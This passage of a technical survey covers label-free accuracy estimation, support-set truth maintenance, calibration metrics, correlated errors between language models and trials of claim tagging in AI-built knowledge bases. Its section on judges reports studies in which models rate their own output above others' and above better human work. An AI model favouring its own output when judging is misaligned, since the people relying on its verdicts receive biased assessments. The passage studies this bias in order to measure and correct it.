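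Votes alone can reveal models' accuracy because accurate models agree with each other more often than poor ones do. Let *a* be twice a model's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. If the models' errors are independent and symmetric, the agreement rate between any two models minus their disagreement rate equals the product of their *a* values.

| Models | Agree | Disagree | Difference |
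|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| X and Z | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| Y and Z | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two differences that involve X and dividing by the third gives the square of X's value: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So X's value is 0.8, and X is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Y and 70% for Z. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same table, so we have to assume that the models do better than guessing. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses a more general version of this pattern.

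The method fails when models share errors. Suppose X and Y are copies of one model that is right 80% of the time, and Z is an independent model that is right 90% of the time. X and Y always agree, and Z agrees with them on 74% of claims. The formula then grades the copies at 100% and Z at 74%, so the most accurate model gets the lowest grade. The voting loop makes the same mistake, because the copies outvote Z whenever they disagree with it.

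Some methods try to detect copying. Li and colleagues explain that these methods look for shared mistakes, since good sources agree on right answers anyway. DEPEN, a 2009 method that *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes, then reduces the copier's vote. But a program can't recognise a shared mistake if it has already accepted it as true. This is a particular danger when most sources are poor. In one extraction task that Li and colleagues cite, 62% of the true answers came from only one or two of the 18 systems.

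With four or more models, a program can also estimate each model's accuracy from every group of three that includes it and check whether the estimates match. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) applies a test of this kind to sets of four classifiers. A mismatch shows that the errors are related, but related errors can also produce matching estimates. For example, if four models are each right 90% of the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0.5, the formula above gives 95% for every model in every group.

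Most truth discovery methods also assume that a source is equally reliable on every claim. An extractor that is good at place names and poor at dates violates this assumption unless the program treats it as two sources. Li and colleagues describe this solution for websites.

### What survives when a source is withdrawn

Truth maintenance records what each derived claim depends on, so a system can determine which stored claims to remove when a source proves false. Probabilities don't provide this information. Researchers developed truth maintenance in the 1970s and 1980s for programs that reason by fixed rules, and *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) adapts it to databases that language models build.

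Each derived claim has one or more support sets, groups of source statements that are each enough to justify it. The claim survives a retraction if at least one of its support sets contains nothing that has gone. For the claim that the footbridge was out of use on New Year's Day 2020, suppose there are three sources:

- **Invoice:** a contractor put up barriers on 12 December 2019.
- **Minutes:** the barriers stayed up without a break until March 2020.
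- **Photograph:** a picture taken on 1 January 2020 shows the barriers across the bridge.

The invoice and the minutes together are enough, and so is the photograph alone. The support sets are therefore {invoice, minutes} and {photograph}.

| Withdrawn | Support set left | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | {photograph} | Yes |
| Photograph | {invoice, minutes} | Yes |
| Invoice and minutes | {photograph} | Yes |
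| Minutes and photograph | None | No |

In the last row, the invoice is still valid, but it can't show that the barriers were up three weeks later. A program that only counted remaining sources would wrongly keep the claim here, while one that deleted everything connected with a withdrawn source would wrongly remove it in the other three cases.

The method extends to claims built on other claims. If a map shows that the road bridge was the only other crossing, the pipeline can derive that walkers had to use it on New Year's Day. That claim's support sets are {invoice, minutes, map} and {photograph, map}. Both include the map, so withdrawing the map removes the claim. The number of sets can grow quickly as claims build on each other. Choudhary keeps at most the eight smallest sets per item, which can cause a program to delete a sound claim but never to keep an unsupported one.

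A claim can survive the withdrawal of a source and still become less likely. If each of the three sources is sound 90% of the time, independently of the others, the invoice and minutes are both sound 81% of the time. The chance that at least one support set is sound, either the invoice and minutes together or the photograph alone, is 1 − (0.19 × 0.10), or 98%. If the photograph is withdrawn, the claim stays in the database, but its confidence should fall to 81%.

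The older programs could rely on their support sets because they applied fixed rules and recorded each step. A language model reports its own support sets, and it may list a source as sufficient when it isn't. A support set can also omit a source that another source depends on. If the photograph is undated and an archivist dated it from the minutes, the second support set should be {photograph, minutes}, and the claim would lose its support if the minutes alone were discredited.

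### What has to be measured

The proofs take their inputs as given, so someone has to measure them. These include how often claims of each kind are true, regardless of what any model reports, and how often each model reports "true" for true claims and for false ones. For a chain, someone has to measure what share of the claims that reach each step intact are passed on faithfully. Multiplying those shares gives the share of claims that come through the whole chain intact, even if the steps' failures are related. For support sets, someone has to remove a source and check whether the remaining evidence still justifies the claim.

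To measure how often models make the same errors, a person who knows the answers must test them all on the same claims. Testing each model on a different set of claims can't measure this, however large the sets are. Even a small test can expose a serious problem. On 200 claims, two models with 10% error rates would both be wrong about twice if their errors were independent, and about 11 times if the correlation between their errors were 0.5.

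## Measurements of model confidence and of agreement between models

Researchers have measured how well models' stated probabilities match the truth and how often different models make the same mistake, mostly on questions with known answers.

### Calibration and ranking

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

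Here n is the number of claims, p is the stated probability that a claim is true, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

If an extractor gives ten dates a confidence of 90% and seven of them are right, each right date adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 2.50, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.25. If the extractor had stated 70% for all ten dates, the score would be 0.21, the lowest possible when every date gets the same confidence. A model's expected score is therefore best when it states its true chance of being right.

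Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. It sorts claims into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of ten percentage points each, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in bin b − share of true claims in bin b|

All ten dates fall into one bin, so their expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20 if the model states 90% confidence and zero if it states 70%. ECE can change with the number of bins, and it doesn't show whether a model was too confident or too cautious.

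A confidence field can also be useless despite a perfect ECE. An extractor that states 70% for every date is perfectly calibrated if 70% are right, but its scores don't help a clerk find the wrong dates. Suppose instead that it extracts ten dates, giving 100% to five that are all right and 40% to five of which two are right. The ECE is still zero, but the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.12, and the clerk can find every error by checking the five dates marked 40%.

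The usual measure of this ranking ability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the extractor that always gives 70% and 0.86 for the one that separates its dates into two groups.

Clerks who can check only a hundred claims a day need confidence figures that rank claims well. They start with the lowest figures, and it doesn't matter to them whether those are 40% or 80%. Calibration matters when a program uses the figures in a calculation, such as multiplying odds or estimating how many false claims a database holds. Both ranking and calibration matter for a rule such as "publish anything above 90%", because a calibrated extractor that gave every claim 70% would leave nothing to publish. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, since maintainers can relabel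 every 90% as 70% but can't use relabelling to separate two claims that received the same number.

### How a pipeline obtains a probability

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A pipeline can read the probability of the token "December" in an extracted date. In a variant called P(True), the pipeline shows the model a finished answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true".

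Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that these figures are fairly well calibrated in a newly trained model and less so once developers train it to act as an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) confirmed this on six newer models with downloadable weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, assistant training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by about 16. ECE rose least in the larger Llama 3.1 (from 0.06 to 0.11) and most in the smallest Gemma 3 (from 0.06 to 0.42).

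A pipeline can ask any model to state its confidence as a percentage, but small models often do this badly. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B trivia questions. The model reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them but got only 57.2% right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. The model's internal state contained much more information about its errors. In the same run, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached an AUROC of 0.701, and a simple classifier trained on its internal activations reached 0.805.

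**Repeated sampling.** The pipeline sends a model the same question several times and counts how many answers agree. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, groups answers by meaning, so that "December 2019" and "the last month of 2019" count as one answer. It then calculates −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of answers in each group. For ten answers, the result is 0 if all mean the same thing, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 2.30 if all differ.

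Agreement between samples is weak evidence on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by people on a computer science course with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, at least 80% of the largest model's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini, when instructed to reason step by step, was wrong 28% of the time at that level of agreement. Part of the agreement came from a bias towards certain positions in the list of options.

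Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but this is not evidence for the method because the figure comes from counting how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires the answer key.

The Kellmouth extractor's confidence of 0.70 is a corrected value, based on checks showing that 140 of its last 200 "high" dates were right. With a sample of that size, the true rate could easily be 6 points higher or lower. Narrowing that margin to 2 points would take about 2,000 checked dates.

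Conformal methods use checked claims to build a list of possible answers that includes the right one at a guaranteed minimum rate. Suppose clerks have checked 99 documents, and the extractor has given a probability to every candidate date in each one. The clerks rank the 99 probabilities it gave to the right dates from highest to lowest, and use the 90th as the cut-off. For a new document, the pipeline keeps every date with at least that probability. This list will contain the right date at least 90% of the time if the new documents resemble the old ones. For Kellmouth, it might contain both December 2019 and March 2021, so a clerk would know to check those two dates.

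| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost nothing, if the provider reveals them | They reflect the choice of wording as well as the facts |
| P(True) | One short extra query, with the same access | Assistant training distorts it |
| Asking for a percentage | A few extra tokens | Answers bunch together at a few high values |
| Repeated sampling | One full query per sample | A consistent mistake looks like certainty |
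| Semantic entropy | The samples, plus a model to group them | The same, plus mistakes in grouping |
| Correction table | Hundreds of checked claims of each type | It expires when the model or the material changes |
| Conformal list | The same | The guarantee is an average over all claims, so one type can do much worse |

### Calibration results for recent models

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and the recall of particular words from well-known books. A final quarter had answers that the models were not supposed to be able to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. For each question, the model picked one of four options and stated a probability.

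Someone who guesses at random with a one-in-four chance of being right, and states 25% confidence, can expect a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) score, 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation. Flash-Lite also did worse than Google's previous models, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

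A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models, but answered only 70.5% of questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If each had given every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer therefore gained much more than Gemini from distinguishing sure answers from doubtful ones, although one person can't represent people in general.

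Average overconfidence hides large differences between easy and hard questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident about logic puzzles but underconfident about the easier school science questions, so subtracting nine points from every confidence figure would have made the figures for school science less accurate.

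One of their tests controlled the difficulty exactly. Each model guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated its confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated 34% confidence on average, when the true probability was 9.6%. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did much better across the whole test, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

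**A model's own answers.** Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Models rated the same answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 points when they gave a percentage, and 27 points when they chose from a scale of words. The effect varied greatly between models. With percentages, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 and under 2 for the larger Llama 3.1.

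A pipeline can easily use this by pasting an extracted claim into a new message, as if a person had written it, before asking for a confidence figure. In the experiment, that improved the calibration of almost every model. But the improvement may come largely from lowering all the figures, which wouldn't help a clerk decide which claims to check.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small reasoning models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to maths problems. Most of their wrong answers also came with high confidence. Good results on life tables therefore don't mean that reasoning models state useful probabilities in general.

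The researchers then trained one of the models with a reward for correct answers and a penalty equal to the squared error of its stated confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, yet average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This happened because this kind of training strengthens or weakens only the replies that the model produces during training, so a model that almost never states a confidence of 40% will almost never be rewarded for doing so.

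To remedy this, they showed the model equal numbers of examples at every confidence level before the reward training. This improved both calibration and ranking with all five training methods they tried. Cacioli's experiment also suggests that models need examples of low confidence. Training on questions that Gemma usually got right lowered its AUROC to 0.509, while adding questions it got wrong raised the AUROC to 0.774. But the model then stated only 5% or 95% confidence, and it answered fewer questions correctly than before.

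**Guessing rates.** Some tests allow a model to decline a question and report how often it guesses instead, often under the name "hallucination rate". The usual version divides wrong answers by all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, rather than by all the questions in the test. These invented results show how much that matters:

| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
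| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Declined | 8 | 42 |
| Guessing rate | 12/20 = 60% | 18/60 = 30% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 12/92 = 13% | 18/58 = 31% |

Model A guesses twice as often when it lacks the answer, but a database filled with its answers would have a smaller share of errors. The guessing rate shows how a model behaves at the limit of its knowledge, while the last row is more useful for choosing an extractor.

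### From test questions to stored claims

Few of these questions resemble the claims that a pipeline stores. Most test recall or reasoning, while an extractor is given the document and makes errors such as misreading a date or dropping a "probably". Multiple-choice questions also limit the possible wrong answers. An extractor can return any date, so there is no chance level like 0.1875 for comparison.

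Test designers choose questions that models often get wrong, because easy ones don't separate good models from bad. A pipeline's claims may be 95% correct, and Michael and colleagues' results suggest that a model that is overconfident on hard questions could be underconfident on such claims. Two of their tests are closer to a pipeline's work, because the models received a passage of text. The models were underconfident when answering comprehension questions about it. They were overconfident when judging supplied answers, which is roughly the job of a checking model; about half of those answers were made up.

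Maintainers therefore have to test their own claims by drawing a random sample from the database and having people compare it with the sources. If 5% of claims are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about ten errors. Ten errors are enough for a rough estimate of the error rate but too few to judge the ranking. Claims from one document also tend to share mistakes, so 200 claims from ten documents provide much less information than 200 claims from 200 documents.

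### Models and probability words

Many pipelines pass on words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers, and one model may have to interpret a word that another chose. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 such expressions into numbers and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words higher probabilities than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. Some people place it near zero and others near 50%. Most models also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people do, so a reader told that an error is "unlikely" may assume a smaller risk than the model would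 assign.

The researchers also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. A model that always answered 50 in the last step would be off by about 25 points on average.

| Model | Average error after the round trip |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
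| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 points |

The large models are good enough for rough communication, but the smallest ones lose nearly all the information. This is a problem because small models are cheap and therefore attractive for the routine steps of a pipeline. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but did not increase agreement between models, and it caused errors in a few. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, and once 90%.

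The numbers that models assign to expressions of uncertainty can also shift with language and context. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal found in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) that GPT-4 differed from people on 12 of 17 expressions. Its typical reading of "we doubt" also differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts. Petridis and colleagues describe other research which found that models assign a word a higher number when they judge the accompanying statement to be true. A checking model could therefore read "unlikely" differently from one claim to the next, which is one more reason to store the number beside the word.

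### How often models make the same mistake

Agreement between models is good evidence for a claim only if the models tend to make mistakes on different claims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

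Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The second pattern is a problem for pipeline builders because the best available models are also the least independent of each other.

Majority voting often does worse than the best single model because models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. On one dataset, the panel of nine judges that Kohli tested got 77.7% right and its best member 84.2%. Voting can still be sensible for a team that has no checked claims to show which model is best.

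Kohli's judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is similar to checking a claim against a page. When all nine agreed, their answer matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have matched it 99.99% of the time. The items included many on which people disagree, so unanimous models may be more reliable on plain facts such as dates.

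**Questions that every model gets wrong.** Voting cannot produce the right answer if none of the models has it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens among 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. Every model failed the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%). The rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%.

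Pairwise correlations can't settle the matter. The table illustrates this with two hypothetical groups of three models, listing which models get each of four questions wrong.

| Question | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, every model gets half the questions wrong and every pair fails together on one question in four. But all three models fail together on question 1 in the first group and never do in the second. A team therefore has to count failures shared by all three models directly. Chen has only 17 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

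The question format also affects how often all models fail together. When Chen asked GPQA's science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. With four options and many models, at least one model will often pick the right letter by luck. Stored claims have no answer options, so multiple-choice tests probably make groups of models look safer than they are.

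**Agreement on true-or-false claims.** Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, came closest to a pipeline's situation by having pairs of models accept or reject fixed statements. They tested 15 models with downloadable weights on five datasets. After they corrected for some models' tendency to answer yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements on average. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that both accepted were false. The tests paired each true statement with a false one, so this share would be lower in a database with few false claims.

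Choosing models from different families did surprisingly little to prevent both from accepting the same false statements. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, the rate of joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another method, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint errors also depend on how accurate each model is, and results varied much more between individual pairs than between families. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than one from a different company.

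Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that needs no known answers. The pipeline asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the footbridge closed before 2020" and "the footbridge closed in 2020 or later". If both models accept both statements, they have certainly shared a mistake. After the same correction, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. It can't catch a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which would happen if both mistook the posting date for the closing date.

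### Judges that favour their own output

Developers often use one model to judge another's work, and the judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. This bias is difficult to measure because a judge that gives its own answers high scores may have written better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing each judge's scores with separate reference judgments of quality.

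*Play Favorites* (2025) controlled statistically for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The size of the effect varies widely between judges and tasks. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers and found differences from −38% to +90%. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three judges' preferences for their own families were only +3.8%, +2.6% and −2.8%.

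Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop judge models from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and concealing the models' names reduced the effect by only about 8%. The judges apparently responded to something in the text itself.

The newest models also favor their own output. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model would be a poor substitute for an editor in approving its own summary.

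Self-preference matters most when a pipeline uses a model to choose the better of two texts. Checking whether a page gives a certain date depends less on taste, but shared errors can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, so the judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake and rejected a right answer whenever it had got the question wrong. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

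### When a second model counts as corroboration

A second model that reads the same page can only check the extraction, and a team can measure how well it does so. Gorbett and colleagues define coverage as the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing:

coverage = 1 − (share of claims both get wrong / the lower of the two error rates)

Suppose the better of two models gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and the other gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, they will share about five, so the coverage, meaning the share of the better model's errors that the other doesn't repeat, is about 90%. If they share 30, it is 40%. If the other model repeats all 50, it is zero, and checking for agreement catches none of the better model's errors.

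A second document of independent origin can corroborate the claim, as long as the models that read the two documents don't misread dates in the same way. When two models agree from memory, their agreement corroborates the claim only if a test shows that their errors on similar claims overlap no more than chance predicts. Kim and colleagues compared models on mostly ten-option questions, and every pair's errors overlapped more than chance predicts.

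In all other cases, the agreement belongs in the tag's verification line, for example as "a second model agreed; coverage 40% on dates", and does not change the claim's information credibility.

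## Trials of claim tagging in AI-built knowledge bases

Four trials from the second half of 2026 applied parts of a tag to claims that models had extracted, derived or recalled, and counted the errors that remained. All four used fixed test collections or scripted conversations, so they don't show how well the methods would work in a live knowledge base.

### Grades for every agent in the chain

Raja's system stores the full provenance of each claim. A registry grades every source, scraper, model and person in that record as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. The grades are specific to a subject, so one model can be reliable on mechanics and weak on optics. Audits of earlier claims raise or lower the grades, and a new version of a model starts without one.

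A chain gets the grade of its least reliable agent, and if the record has a gap, the grade can be no higher than weak. A separate check compares the claim's content with what the knowledge base already holds. The grade and the result of this check together determine what happens to the claim.

| Chain | Content consistent | Content contradicts | Content can't be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, every agent reliable | Serve | Human review | Serve with a caveat |
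| Complete, but an agent is ungraded or only acceptable | Serve with a caveat | Hold for review | Hold for review |
| A weak agent or a gap | Hold until another chain supports it | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| A rejected agent | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Raja extracted 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and treated the textbook wording as correct. A program randomly assigned each claim a scraper and a model, then damaged some claims by swapping digits, flipping signs or dropping a "not". Raja fixed the fault rates in advance, used 30% of the claims to grade the agents, and tested the system on the remaining 14,001. With five subjects and ten random assignments, each agent could receive up to 50 grades.

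| Agent | Fault rate | Grades earned |
|---|---|---|
| Current scraper | 1% | Reliable in all 50 |
| Good model | 2% | Acceptable in all 50 |
| Weak model | 15% | Rejected in 49, weak in 1 |
| Old scraper | 18% | None |

The system quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected agent, and its log records which agent was responsible for each. This confirms that the program follows its own rule, but the rule probably also quarantines many undamaged claims. A model that damages 15% of claims leaves 85% intact. Even if every quarantined claim had also passed through the old scraper, about 70% of them should have been undamaged.

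The old scraper had the highest fault rate and never received a grade. Raja attributes the missing grade to too few of its claims being available for grading in any one subject. That is hard to reconcile with the random assignment of scrapers and with Raja's remark that this scraper was among the largest sources of faults. The missing grade did no visible harm, because the system holds for review most claims that involve an ungraded agent. It would matter more if the content check passed more claims. Raja recommends monitoring how much evidence each grade rests on and treating a persistent shortage as a risk.

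Raja's system served very few claims, never more than 4.8%. Raja had planned to compare it with a simpler system that served the claims with the highest confidence scores. The two were to be compared when serving the same share of claims, starting at 20%, which Raja's system never reached. None of the claims it served was damaged, while about 15–16% of the simpler system's were. A random 4.8% of the test claims would have included about 100 damaged ones, so luck can't explain this result. Part of it may come from the simulated reviewer, who settled the claims sent for review and never made a mistake.

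The simpler system was also a weak baseline. The program calculated that system's confidence scores from surface features of the text before it damaged anything, so the scores couldn't reflect the damage. Raja therefore doesn't claim to have beaten this baseline.

The bottleneck was the content check, which compared words instead of meanings and was inconclusive for most sentences. In a separate test of the grading thresholds, the system served 7.1–10.0% of claims, so the 4.8% limit depends on the settings. But at the thresholds where it served the most claims, the system recovered only one of the four grades or none.

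Raja's rule for corroboration lets a second, independent chain raise the grade of a weak claim. In one test, a program looked for sentences with similar meanings in English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, and the rule raised the grade in all 603 pairs. In a small sample checked by hand, only 65% of the matches were clearly about the same fact, so many of the upgrades may have been based only on similar wording. It is also doubtful that the two sites are independent, since editors often write Simple English Wikipedia articles by simplifying those on English Wikipedia.

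Two claims can contradict each other as written and both be correct in context. In an earlier run on physics textbooks, a model flagged 19 contradictions, and a manual review confirmed all of them. In every case, both statements were true in their own field. For example, momentum is mass times velocity for a ball, but Planck's constant divided by wavelength for a photon. The remedy was to add a qualifier, since automatically deleting one claim would have removed a correct statement each time.

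### Receipts for derived claims

Choudhary tested support sets, which are groups of source statements that would each justify a claim. The model that creates a claim also lists its support sets in what Choudhary calls a receipt. When someone withdraws a source, a program uses the receipts to remove any claim that has lost its support, without calling a model.

In the main trial, Claude Sonnet built a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them) from the abstracts of 300 cancer papers, 61 of them since retracted. Most of the graph's 24,381 items were relations that a program derived by fixed rules, but the model also wrote 59 summaries and made 165 merges, which are decisions that two names refer to the same thing.

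Choudhary then ran 300 searches and counted a search as contaminated if its top ten results included an item that the model would no longer produce without the withdrawn evidence. The withdrawn evidence was the retracted papers in one test and every statement that used a relation judged unsound in the other.

| Clean-up method | Contaminated searches, retracted papers | Contaminated searches, unsound relation |
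|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| Delete the directly extracted claims | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Follow every receipt | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follow receipts, but delete every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Current systems delete only the extracted claims, which barely helps because most of the contamination is in items derived from those claims. Both methods that use receipts kept at least 99.8% of the results that a perfect clean-up would have returned.

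However, a much simpler method did almost as well. Deleting everything with any link to the withdrawn evidence eliminated contamination and lost at most 1.6 percentage points of sound results. This method needs only a list of sources for each item, which many systems already store. The receipts therefore mainly help by preventing the deletion of sound claims, which matters most where lost claims are hard to replace.

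**Checking the receipts.** Models write these receipts themselves, so Choudhary audits them. Suppose a receipt lists the photograph of the Kellmouth barriers as enough to show that the bridge was out of use. The audit hides the other evidence and asks the model five times whether it would still reach that conclusion. The receipt's claim that the photograph is enough passes if the model says yes at least four times and fails if it says yes at most once. Choudhary excludes claims that get two or three yeses from the score.

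Merge receipts agreed with the audit in 68% of cases after the retractions and in 85% after the loss of the unsound relation. Summary receipts agreed in 33% and 36% of cases, but these figures are based on only 7 and 25 affected summaries. Every error in the summary receipts kept a summary that should have been removed. In ten further tests with randomly chosen papers, 41% of summary receipts wrongly kept content that should have been removed, compared with 18% of merge receipts.

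Most of this happened because the system stored one list of evidence for each summary instead of one for each sentence. The system therefore kept an entire summary if a source still supported its first sentence, even after every other sentence had lost its evidence. When Choudhary asked for one receipt per sentence, agreement with the audit rose to 100% and 88%. The clean-up could then keep 33 of the 35 affected summaries by removing only their unsupported sentences.

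The change also took the 59 summaries from 181 sentences averaging 16 words to 857 averaging seven. The shorter sentences are easier to check, but people may not want to read them. The final rates of 0.4% and 0.8% don't depend on this repair, because they come from deleting every affected summary.

Choudhary tried rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers, a seemingly more direct way to find what depended on them, but the model's random variation between runs hid the effect of the retraction. Two builds from identical documents differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

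The audit tests whether the model would still produce a claim, not whether the remaining sources support it. If the model learned the claim in training, the claim passes even when no evidence for it remains. A second Claude model gave the same result as the audit on more than 90% of the items, but it may have learned many of the same claims in training. Choudhary proposes a human check, which nobody has done yet.

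### Deciding what to check first

In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated how reviewers could best spend limited checking time. They used facts that four models had extracted from 500 documents. One model ran with two prompts, making five configurations. In the best configuration, 53% of the extracted facts that the researchers could match to the benchmark were correct.

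Some facts may have been marked wrong because of faults in the benchmark's own answers. Two other models judged that the documents supported 16–21% of the facts marked wrong. Accepting those judgments would raise the Qwen model's precision from 42% to 54%, but no person has checked them.

A reviewer in this simulation can check either a whole fact or a shared entity, such as which bridge the name "Kellmouth footbridge" refers to. Checking a shared entity corrects that part of every fact that uses it. Lin and colleagues prove that one error probability per fact is enough for planning only if every available check that touches a fact covers all of it. When a check can repair only part of a fact, the planner also needs information about which errors occur together. For each group of parts that the checks can repair, it needs the probability that the fact is wrong and all its errors lie within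 that group.

In their example, two entities are each used in one fact, and there is time to check only one entity. The first fact has a 60% chance of having both the wrong entity and the wrong relation. The second has a 40% chance of having the wrong entity, with no other errors. A common-sense ranking multiplies each entity's error rate by the number of facts that use it, which gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the first entity ranks higher. But correcting the first entity repairs no facts, because the relation is still wrong. Checking the second repairs 0.4 facts on average.

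In graphs that joined information from many documents, 28–29% of the wrong facts had errors in more than one part. The table shows the errors left in one set of new documents after each plan had used the same budget, a fifth of what checking everything would require.

| Plan | Errors left, Qwen's facts | Errors left, GPT-4.1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Check whole facts only | 4,057 | 4,908 |
| Also check entities, ranked by error rate × number of uses | 4,251 | 5,137 |
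| Also check entities, treating the parts' errors as independent | 3,987 | 4,827 |
| Also check entities, modelling the errors together | 4,005 | 4,845 |

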